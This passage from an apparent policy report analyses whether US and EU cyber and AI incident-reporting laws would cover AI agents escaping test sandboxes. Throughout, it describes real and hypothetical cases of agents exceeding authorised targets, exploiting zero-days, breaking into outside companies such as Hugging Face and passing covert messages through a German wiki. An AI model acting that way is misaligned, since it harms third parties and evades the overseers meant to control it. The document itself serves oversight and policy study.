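Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. If it reasonably believed by then that a substantial incident had occurred, its report to CISA was due on 16 July, the day it told the public. The report would have described an unknown AI agent. An update naming OpenAI would have followed, probably around 20 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials. CISA would have learned who was responsible at about the same time as everyone else, but it would have had more technical detail and could have warned other companies several days earlier.

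The reporting duty applies to a covered entity that "experiences" an incident. OpenAI falls outside it because its agents caused the incident that Hugging Face experienced. CISA could argue that a company also experiences what its own agents do, but a court would be unlikely to accept that reading because the statute elsewhere refers to a covered entity that is "the victim of a covered cyber incident".

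CISA's powers to investigate have the same limit. After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, the agency could have demanded information from Hugging Face if the company had failed to report, but could not have subpoenaed OpenAI's records of the attack.

It is less clear whether the break-ins at OpenAI itself were reportable. Staff discovered the takeover of the package server on 5 July. OpenAI might argue that the intruder was its own agent, acting on instructions to hack. But it had told the agents to attack practice targets, and the exclusion for good-faith testing covers only activity that the owner of the attacked system specifically requested. It is harder to say whether the loss of one server in a test environment is "substantial".

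If it was, and OpenAI understood this on 5 July, a report was due on 8 July, three days before the agents first entered Hugging Face. The report would probably not have prevented the attack, because it would have described a compromised server at OpenAI and given CISA no particular reason to think of Hugging Face.

Larch's harmless escape is probably not reportable, for a different reason. The statute excludes an event that "imminently, but not actually" jeopardises a system, so danger to outside systems does not count if the agent stops in time. The agent actually jeopardised Larch's own file-transfer server by exploiting a flaw in it, but it stole and disrupted nothing, so the incident is probably not substantial. If someone at Larch had instead connected the sandbox to the internet by mistake, and the agent had merely used the connection, there would arguably be no cyber incident at all.

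A reporting duty that falls only on victims also depends on the victim noticing the incident. Under the draft rule, a company's 72-hour deadline would start only once it believed an incident had occurred. Two of the companies that Claude broke into did not know until Anthropic voluntarily told them, so without that contact they could have stayed silent for months without breaking the law.

### The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule

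The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, already requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. Unlike a CIRCIA report, this disclosure is public. It covers the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely impact on the company, as CNA explains.

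OpenAI was privately held in July 2026, so the rule did not apply to it. If it had been listed, it would have had to consider whether the attack on Hugging Face was material. If it had decided on Monday 20 July, the day its staff found the stolen credentials, that the attack was material, disclosure would have been due on Friday 24 July, three days after OpenAI actually disclosed the attack. Much as under CIRCIA, it would also have been open to argument whether an attack by a company's agents on somebody else is the company's own cybersecurity incident.

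In the milder cases, a stock market listing would probably have changed nothing, because investors have little reason to care about one false tip to the Philadelphia police or 20 incomplete visa forms. An intrusion that is a disaster for a small victim may also be financially trivial for the large developer whose agent carried it out. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is listed, yet the public learned only in September of the May incident involving Gemini and three other companies. If Alphabet judged the incident immaterial, the SEC rule may not have required it to disclose anything sooner.

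The rule could still be useful after a breakout large enough to expose the developer to lawsuits or the loss of major customers. Even then, the developer would report the likely cost to investors, whereas CISA would want to know how the agents got out and whether others were still outside the developer's control.

State laws on data breaches leave a similar gap. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and CNA notes that these laws apply to AI companies too. The laws would apply if an agent copied customer records, but not if it took only source code or escaped its sandbox without taking anything.

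### What CISA and Congress would have to change

CISA could make some of the necessary changes itself, because the statute lets it amend the final rule after another round of public comment. It could name frontier developers as a type of covered entity, which would matter if the final rule drops the size test. When CISA chooses covered entities, it has to consider how much a break-in at an organisation would help someone disrupt critical infrastructure, including through access to the organisation's "penetration testing tools or techniques". A model that can write working exploits fits the description of such a tool fairly well.

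CISA could also add questions to the form about the model, the instructions it received and the safeguards the developer had switched off, because the statute's list of required contents for an incident report is a minimum.

Only Congress could extend the reporting duty from the organisation that experiences an incident to the developer whose agent causes one, because the word "experienced" is in the statute's definition of a covered cyber incident and CISA cannot remove it by rule. This is the most important amendment because it would have covered OpenAI in July. It would also have given CISA a way to demand the agents' transcripts, since CISA can subpoena any covered entity that fails to make a required report.

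That change alone would miss Larch's harmless escape. Congress would also have to lift the exclusion of events that only imminently endanger a system, at least for AI agents. It would then have to add a trigger based on what the agent did, because CISA cannot require reports of incidents below the statute's minimum level of harm. An agent that escapes its sandbox and then stops causes almost no harm but shows that the sandbox does not work.

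The draft's record-keeping rule also needs amending. A company must preserve evidence only once it reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, and only the records it still has. Zack Finstad of the security firm Logically pointed out in Infosecurity Magazine that some systems keep only 30 days of information, so a company that discovers an incident after 60 days may have nothing left to preserve. Anthropic took at least 85 days to find the earliest of its first three incidents, and found it only because it had kept the transcripts. A useful duty would therefore require developers to keep transcripts of risky tests for a fixed period, whether or not they suspect an incident.

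None of these amendments would produce a report on a model's exploit capability, which would need a duty of its own.

Congress would also have to decide when the new duties begin. More than four and a half years after CIRCIA became law, none of its existing duties has taken effect. A duty to report breakouts, added to the same part of the statute, could be delayed just as long unless the amendment set its own start date.

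## How EU cyber-incident reporting works, and what it misses

Two EU laws already require cyber-incident reports. The NIS2 Directive requires organisations that provide important services to report serious incidents affecting those services. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to report attacks that exploit flaws in their products. A breakout could lead to a report under either law, but the report would probably come from the victim or the maker of a flawed product, not from the agent's developer.

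### The victim's report under NIS2

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), usually called NIS2, allows member states to set stricter rules when they write it into national law. It covers the types of organisation listed in its two annexes, such as drinking water suppliers, but most must be at least medium-sized to qualify. Telecoms providers and the only supplier of an essential service in a member state qualify at any size.

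It is unclear whether a frontier developer would qualify. The directive names cloud computing services, data centres and search engines, among other digital businesses, but not AI developers. A developer that sells remote access to its models might count as a cloud computing service, which the directive defines as on-demand access to a flexible pool of shared computing resources. But the developer's customers buy a model's output and have no control over the computers that produce it.

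Under NIS2, an incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of services that run on computer systems. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation or considerable damage to others. This threshold is lower than the one in the draft CIRCIA rule because the serious harm need only be possible, although something must already have been compromised.

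Article 23 requires a report only when an incident has a significant impact on the organisation's provision of its own services, and an AI agent can break into another company without affecting its developer's services at all. A regulator might argue that damage to others is enough, since the definition of "significant" includes it, but that argument is probably weak because it would make the words about the organisation's own services almost meaningless.

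An organisation reports a significant incident to its national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or, in some countries, to another authority. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, it sends an early warning that indicates whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether other countries could be affected. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a fuller notification with an initial assessment of the damage and any technical traces of the intruder. Within a month of that notification, it sends a final report that gives the probable root cause. If the incident is still going on then, it sends a progress report instead, and the final report is due within a month after it has dealt with the incident.

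The CSIRT must in turn respond to the early warning, within 24 hours where possible, and offer advice if the organisation wants it. It tells ENISA and other affected member states where appropriate, particularly if the incident crosses borders. After consulting the organisation, it can also inform the public or require the organisation to do so.

NIS2 also defines a near miss, an event that could have compromised data or services but did not. Organisations can report near misses voluntarily, and ENISA receives anonymised figures on them every three months. CIRCIA's mandatory reporting does not cover such events, so the EU is somewhat closer to having a category for an AI agent that escapes and then stops.

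### The manufacturer's report under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) applies directly in every member state. Most of it takes effect on 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties in Article 14 began on 11 September 2026. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that these duties cover products already on the market. According to another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, they also continue after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, but manufacturers do not have to search their old products for past attacks.

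One trigger is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning a flaw for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it against a system without the owner's permission. The other is a severe incident affecting the product's security. An incident is severe if it damages, or could damage, the product's ability to protect important data or functions. It is also severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code running in the product or in a user's systems. For example, if an intruder tampered with a manufacturer's update server, the next update might carry malicious code to every customer.

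The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of either kind of event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or another remedy becomes available, so a slow fix delays the report. For a severe incident, it is due a month after the 72-hour notification, whether or not there is a fix. Addleshaw Goddard points out that a customer complaint or a media report can start the 24-hour and 72-hour periods, because the manufacturer does not control how it learns of an attack.

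The manufacturer must also tell the affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the problem and how to protect themselves. If it does not tell them in time, the CSIRT can. A CIRCIA report, by contrast, goes to the government, and CISA decides what to pass on. For a flaw in a widely used program, telling users directly may well prevent more attacks than telling the authorities.

The reporting duty will extend to open-source stewards, organisations that support open-source software without selling it as manufacturers, on 11 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). Until then, if an agent escapes through a program that only a steward maintains, the steward may have no duty to report it. Even after that date, stewards will have to report only to the extent that they are involved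 in developing a product, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026).

### Who sees a report, and who may have to wait

On ENISA's platform, a manufacturer selects the CSIRT that will handle its report, normally the one in the country where the company makes most of its decisions about product security. Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026) reports that neither the Commission nor ENISA has listed the factors that determine the right choice, and suggests that for most companies the relevant place would be an engineering site rather than the headquarters. A manufacturer that chooses the wrong CSIRT may have to file again.

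The CSIRT forwards the report to its counterparts abroad and gives the national market surveillance authorities the information they need to enforce the Act. If the report is relevant to a large cyber crisis, ENISA can brief the EU's network for managing such crises. Once a fix is available and the flaw is public, ENISA adds the flaw to the European vulnerability database if the manufacturer agrees.

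One of the two ways to hold information back is for the CSIRT to delay forwarding a report. It must then immediately tell ENISA why it is delaying and when it expects to forward the report, which ENISA can normally still read.

In particularly exceptional circumstances, even ENISA learns only that a report exists, which product it concerns, the general nature of the exploit, and that someone has raised security concerns. For this to apply, the manufacturer must indicate in its 72-hour notification that attackers have used the flaw only in the CSIRT's own country, that sharing the details would harm that country's essential interests, or that sharing them would create an imminent high risk. If ENISA thinks the limited information points to a systemic risk, it can recommend, but not order, that the CSIRT release the full report.

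The secrecy is justified because manufacturers often have to report a flaw before they have a fix, so the platform accumulates details of weaknesses that attackers can still use. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, describes the collection as an extraordinary target. But secrecy is a problem when an AI breaks out. A zero-day that an agent has just used to leave its sandbox could easily meet the third condition, and then a single national team might hold all the details while the agent was still active in other countries.

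### The platform's first two months

ENISA does not appear to have published figures on the reports filed since the platform opened, and its first report on trends is not due until September 2028. It is therefore too early to judge whether manufacturers are complying or whether the warnings are useful.

Help Net Security listed several limitations of the platform at launch. It works only in English, and manufacturers have to type each report into a web form because their own software cannot submit one. A representative can file up to 20 reports while the CSIRT is still confirming that the person acts for the manufacturer, so this check should not delay an urgent warning.

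For AI breakouts, the platform's most important omission is voluntary reporting. The Act allows anyone, not only manufacturers, to report a vulnerability, threat, incident or near miss to a CSIRT or ENISA, but the platform will accept these reports only in a later phase. Until then, an AI developer that wants to report a harmless escape would have to contact a CSIRT or ENISA outside the platform.

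### The proposal for a single entry point

A company hit by one attack may have to report it under several EU laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under five of them, a secure platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act* lists the five as the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and laws on financial firms' digital resilience, electronic identification and critical entities. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, is not among them.

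France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the idea. Their joint paper, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), objected that an EU-level entry point "would only add more complexity to incident response and notification". The objection is reasonable, because national teams help the victims, and sending reports through ENISA first could slow those teams down. By June, an agenda from the Council of the EU (2026), where member states' governments negotiate legislation, included a proposed article on a national entry point instead. Governments were due to agree a position at the end of that month, but the Council took the item off the agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*.

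The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Each country would have its own entry point for reports under different EU laws, and the EU would provide only an information point and more harmonised procedures (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). Companies would have 96 hours to report a personal data breach, and would have to report only breaches likely to create a high risk for people (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026).

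None of this is law yet. Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin only after the Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Either version would change where companies send their reports but would not require AI developers to report any breakout they don't already have to report.

### An agent escapes through another company's product

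The hypothetical Larch case shows how the two laws would work together. Larch's agent uses a zero-day in Quill's file-transfer program to leave its sandbox, then copies customer records from a water utility. In this version of the case, Quill sells the program in the EU, and the utility is an EU company large enough for NIS2 to cover. No regulator appears to have applied either law to a breakout, so the results in the table are an interpretation of the legal texts.

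| Company | Relevant law | Duty to report | First deadline | What the company knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quill, the product's maker | Cyber Resilience Act | Probably | 24 hours after it learns of the attack | The flaw and how to fix it |
| The water utility | NIS2 | Probably | 24 hours after it learns of the theft | The missing records and the intruder's traces |
| Larch, the agent's developer | Neither, on the likeliest reading | Probably not | None | The agent's instructions, its actions and how it got out |

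Quill's duty to report depends partly on whether the agent is a "malicious actor", a term the Act does not define. Nobody at Larch meant any harm, and the agent is neither a person nor an organisation. But the agent exploited the flaw without permission, because Larch had told it to attack practice targets, not the server at the edge of its sandbox. The duty exists to warn people about flaws already being used in attacks. Quill's other customers face the same danger whether or not the agent counts as malicious, so a CSIRT would probably want the report.

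Quill might have to report anyway, because a severe incident does not require a malicious actor. The manufacturer only has to say in its early warning whether it suspects malicious or unlawful acts. The agent ran hostile code on the server of Larch, a Quill customer, which seems to fit the definition of a severe incident. But on this reading, nearly every exploited vulnerability would also be a severe incident, and the Act would hardly need separate rules for the two.

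The theft from the utility is probably a significant incident. It may not have affected the water supply, but the utility uses customer records to run its service, and their theft could do customers considerable damage. The utility would also have to report a breach of personal data under the GDPR, currently within 72 hours. It could not name the intruder in either report unless Larch had come forward.

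Suppose Larch discovers the escape at noon on Monday. It tells Quill at noon on Tuesday, so Quill's early warning is due at noon on Wednesday and its fuller notification at noon on Friday. Larch tells the utility at noon on Thursday, so the utility's early warning is due at noon on Friday and its fuller notification at noon on Sunday. But Larch has no reporting duty of its own. If it tells neither company and neither detects the attack, their deadlines never start.

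From December 2027, the Act will require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its own product to tell the component's maker. This duty would not cover Larch, which uses Quill's program to run a test environment and does not build it into anything it sells. Larch could voluntarily report the flaw to a CSIRT, which would have to inform Quill without undue delay if attackers were exploiting it.

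OpenAI's package server in July 2026 was a real case of this kind. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's software on 6 July. JFrog's early warning would have been due on 7 July and its fuller notification on 9 July if the Act's reporting duties had already applied, and if JFrog had sold the software in the EU and received reliable evidence of a malicious attack. Both dates fall before 11 July, when the agents first entered Hugging Face.

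Even so, the reports would probably not have protected Hugging Face. They would have described a flaw in JFrog's software, but the agents got into Hugging Face another way. To see the danger, an authority would have needed to know that hundreds of agents had taken over the server and that OpenAI was about to restart the tests. JFrog could not have reported that unless OpenAI had told it.

### Whether a model is a "product with digital elements"

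Larch would have a duty under the Cyber Resilience Act only if its model were a "product with digital elements" available on the EU market. The Act defines such a product as software or hardware, together with any remote data processing that it needs to perform one of its functions and for which the manufacturer is responsible. A product is available on the EU market if someone supplies it there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity.

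An unreleased model does not meet the market condition. This alone excludes most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, which were instances of an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, so whether they are covered depends on how customers use that model.

A model that customers only reach over the internet is probably not a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Act is not binding, but enforcement authorities will probably follow it. According to the summary of the guidance in Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Act covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems, but not software that runs remotely and that users merely access. On that reading, the Act would not cover a chatbot on a website or a model that other companies' programs call over the internet.

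A downloaded app, by contrast, is itself a product. A chat app cannot work without the model on the developer's servers, so the model could count as the app's remote data processing. Oddly, the law would then cover the same model when a customer reaches it through the app but not through a browser.

Models that users can download and run themselves are also a borderline case. The Act defines software as computer code, whereas a model consists mostly of numbers produced by training. A developer that supplies the model with the program needed to run it would struggle to argue that the package is not software.

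But the Act would not cover a breakout even if the model were treated as a product. Its duties concern flaws that attackers exploit in the product, and incidents that weaken the product's ability to protect data or functions. When Larch's agent breaks into the utility, the product under attack belongs to the utility or one of its suppliers. The rule on malicious code in a user's systems does not apply either, because the utility does not use Larch's model. Larch might have to report if an outsider hijacked its app, but not if the agent broke out on its own.

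### What an EU instrument would have to add

The EU would first have to make the source of the harm responsible for reporting it. It could amend NIS2 to name frontier developers and require them to report when their agents compromise other people's systems, whether or not the developers' own services are affected. It could use the existing definition of a near miss to extend this duty to harmless escapes, which organisations can now report voluntarily. Developers should also have to tell the affected organisations quickly, because those organisations' reporting deadlines start only when they become aware of the incident.

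Covering unreleased models would be harder under the Cyber Resilience Act, because the whole Act applies only to products on the market. Adding a paragraph to Article 14 would not be enough. The reporting duty would have to fall on the company that develops or tests the model, perhaps on the ground that it already sells other models in the EU.

A reporting duty that applied only to tests run in the EU would miss most of the known cases. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and an agent in an American test environment can reach a European website as easily as an American one. For example, outside researchers found agents linked to OpenAI on DseWiki, a German site.

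The existing rules on where to send a report would also fail for breakouts. Under the Act, a manufacturer with no main establishment in the EU reports in the country of its representative or, failing that, of its importer, its distributor, or the largest group of its users, in that order. An unreleased model may have none of these. Naming one EU recipient for breakout reports would solve this.

The obvious body to notify of an AI agent's attack is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the AI Act. That Act has its own reporting duty, but the reporting articles of NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act do not mention the AI Office. A CSIRT that learned of such an attack could contact the AI Office informally, but those articles do not require it to.

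Under the Cyber Resilience Act, CSIRTs must already give market surveillance authorities the information they need to enforce the Act. A new instrument could follow this model and require CSIRTs to give the AI Office the information it needs. The AI Office would have to share information with CSIRTs too, because it could question the developer about the model, while they could warn the companies that the agent might reach next. CSIRTs could withhold the technical details of an unfixed zero-day, which the AI Office would not usually need.

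A regulation would probably be quicker than an amendment to NIS2, which each country would have to write into its own law. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began 21 months after the Act entered into force, and CIRCIA's have still not begun. A member state could probably act sooner, because NIS2 allows stricter national rules if they are consistent with EU law. Developers might then face a different duty in each country, the kind of duplication the Commission hoped to reduce with its single entry point.

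## What existing AI laws require

The European Union and three US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 were in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that no US federal law clearly requires a developer to report a breakout.

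Unlike cyber law, these laws place the duty to report on the company whose model caused the incident. Their main weakness is that they mostly require a report only when an incident causes death, injury or some other grave result. The Hugging Face breach caused neither death nor injury. OpenAI reported it to the EU, where its duty to report was arguable, while California officials concluded that their law did not require a report.

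### The AI Act's duty to report

The EU duty applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are models that can do many kinds of task and are capable enough to pose a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these providers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay", but the article sets no number of days.

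The duty has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), providers of models that were on the market before the duty began generally have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2026, OpenAI was therefore legally bound by the duty for its newer models, but the AI Office could not yet fine it for breaching it.

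Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these outcomes, which DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, lists:

- somebody's death, or serious damage to somebody's health
- serious disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that cannot be reversed
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
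- serious harm to property or the environment.

All of these are consequences, so an agent's escape from its sandbox is covered only if it leads to one of them. DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of its terms undefined or vague, which has drawn broad criticism from industry.

The definition also refers to an AI system, whereas Article 55 is about models. This difference matters less for breakouts, because an agent is a model connected to tools, which fits the usual idea of a system. It could matter more if somebody stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since a thief can copy them from storage while no system is running.

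In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission has tried to widen the definition of a serious incident to include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines are not binding. The guidelines show how the AI Office is likely to read the Act, so a cautious developer would follow them. A developer could still argue in court that the Commission may interpret the list in Article 3 but cannot add to it, and that a breach must therefore cause one of the listed outcomes to count as a serious incident.

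### Deadlines in the code of practice

The general-purpose AI code of practice replaces "undue delay" with fixed periods. The code is voluntary, and providers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The period depends on the type of harm and starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
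| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| The death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A developer has twice as long to report a death as a cyber breach. This is probably because an intrusion can spread while the authorities wait for a report, and because it may take longer to establish that a model contributed to a death.

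The code treats the copying of a model's weights out of the developer's control as a serious cybersecurity breach, whether a thief or the model itself copies them. If a model at Larch, the hypothetical developer, copied its own weights to a rented server and did nothing else, Larch would have to tell the AI Office within five days, even if nobody had yet been harmed. This is the closest the code comes to a reporting trigger based on a model's behaviour.

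The code has no obvious deadline for other harmless breakouts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* makes this point about DseWiki, a dormant German site that OpenAI's agents used without permission to pass messages to one another. According to the researchers' count in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), 3,103 agents made 14,666 changes to the site between 11 May and 2 July. In some cases the agents also tried to exploit flaws in the site. But they stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm, so it is still doubtful whether this was a serious incident.

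### Whether the Act covered the Hugging Face breach

Article 55 would cover the Hugging Face breach only if the breach counted as a serious incident and the Act applied to a model that its developer was still testing.

Fischer and Presta say the breach arguably falls outside the definition, because it caused no death or injury, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue instead in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable, though future ones may not be.

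The definition leaves some room for that view. Hugging Face lost private code and credentials, and a court that counted data and computer systems as property could regard this as serious harm to property. The agents also used Hugging Face users' login details, and the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU. Neither argument is certain to succeed. The case is much clearer under the Commission's guidelines and the code, because the agents plainly caused a serious cybersecurity breach.

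The dispute over whether the Act applies during testing is harder to settle, because Commission statements differ. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier gave a narrower account in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, saying that the Commission could enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider lost control of a model in a way that affected the EU's internal market. A Commission official quoted by the Italian technology site Punto Informatico said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would become applicable if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging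 Face.

These statements lead to the same conclusion about Hugging Face but differ on an escape that affects nobody in the EU. In that case, the provider's duties would already apply under the first statement but not under the official's.

Critics argue that the Act is product legislation, built around events such as "placing on the market". Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, made this point to Soares and said that nobody has settled how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. Four members of the European Parliament go further and argue that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, so the Commission can hardly dismiss him as someone who misunderstands the law, although his opinion does not bind a court.

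Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is placed on the market, which supports the critics. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, however, which supports the Commission. OpenAI did not plan a real-world test, but its agents were operating in the real world once they entered Hugging Face's servers. The Commission would probably have to persuade a court that an accident can move a test outside the exclusion.

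OpenAI's case would be weaker than the critics' argument suggests, because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. The Commission could argue that the duty applies simply because a released model was involved in the attack. OpenAI could reply that it was running the model internally with its usual safeguards switched off, so the agents were not the product its customers use. The Commission would probably have the stronger argument, because Article 55 concerns the model, not the classifiers around it.

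OpenAI probably had a duty to report the Hugging Face breach. If only the unreleased research model had taken part, that duty would depend almost entirely on the disputed reading of the Act.

### What the companies told Brussels

On 31 July, the day after Anthropic published its first three incidents, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission directly before telling the public, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

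OpenAI could easily have met the code's deadline. Its staff found the stolen Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, so a first report was due by 25 July, and OpenAI went public on 21 July. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July, so a report would have been due by 29 July, and it published a day after that, on 30 July. A briefing shortly before publication could have come before or after the deadline. An informal briefing is also not the same as a report on the template that the Commission published for this purpose in November 2025.

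OpenAI eventually reported the Hugging Face breach formally, but its record on other incidents is less clear. News reports conflict on whether it reported the DseWiki incident, and public evidence does not settle the question. On 7 September, two days after OpenAI confirmed the incident, Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web and ABC Color took him to mean the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported Hugging Face but not the wiki. Regnier declined to say when the report had arrived, so he may have been referring to the one about Hugging Face.

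The Commission was clearer about RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that the company could not confirm the attempted attack. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

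This does not prove that OpenAI broke the law, because if its account is right, nothing on the list in Article 3 had happened. Euractiv inferred that the company may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly, which the text of the Act allows. But the example shows how much the duty depends on the developer's judgement. OpenAI decided whether the event was serious, and the AI Office would have known nothing to the contrary if outsiders had not published their findings.

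### Information requests, and no confirmed formal investigation

Evidence up to 9 November indicates that the EU's AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. It does not support several reports that the EU has opened an investigation into the companies.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can issue a legally binding request for documents and any further information needed to show that a provider complies. A legal guide on Mondaq describes such a request as an investigative tool used before formal compliance proceedings. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever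 is higher, for breaking the rules, ignoring a request or answering one misleadingly.

The AI Office sent its first requests in late August. One set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The other went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients at first. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that in October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

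Later reports repeated the word "investigation". On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the EU was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Punto Informatico also wrote that the Commission had opened an investigation, but the only step it described was a request for information. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta, citing the Euronews article, wrote that the AI Office had judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

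Virkkunen has since given a more specific account. She told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on Friday 6 November, this time about the incidents themselves, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had answered the earlier requests, and the AI Office was still analysing their answers. Asked what might follow, she said that requests for information always come first and that it was also possible to open investigations. The Commission had therefore probably not opened a formal investigation when she spoke. The AI Office was investigating in the everyday sense of asking questions, and it may have gone further since.

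Virkkunen said the Commission asked its November questions because it had received incident reports but had no overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. Rep. Casar's office had asked Anthropic a similar question about the number of incidents without a reporting law to rely on, but the Commission did not know the number even with one.

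The AI Office may also struggle to follow up on what it learns. It has about 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few. An EU official told AFP, the news agency that wrote The New Indian Express article, that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends so much on American technology. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that the EU rules do not require an independent external investigation of an incident, or require developers to share its lessons across the industry.

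### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

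SB 53 avoids the European dispute about models in testing because it covers companies based on what they have trained, whether or not they have released the model. A company's report must also say whether the incident was associated with internal use. If SB 53 had the AI Act's list of harms, it would probably have been a stronger basis than the AI Act for a report on Hugging Face.

Its definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower, however. An event qualifies only if it meets one of these descriptions:

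- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, in a way that "results in death or bodily injury".
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- A developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The deception must take place "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

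A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain listed conduct by the model, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI's agents did both of these things at Hugging Face, so the legislature had foreseen this kind of event. But nobody died or was injured, and no estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. The incident therefore doesn't fit the descriptions based on stolen weights, catastrophic harm or loss of control.

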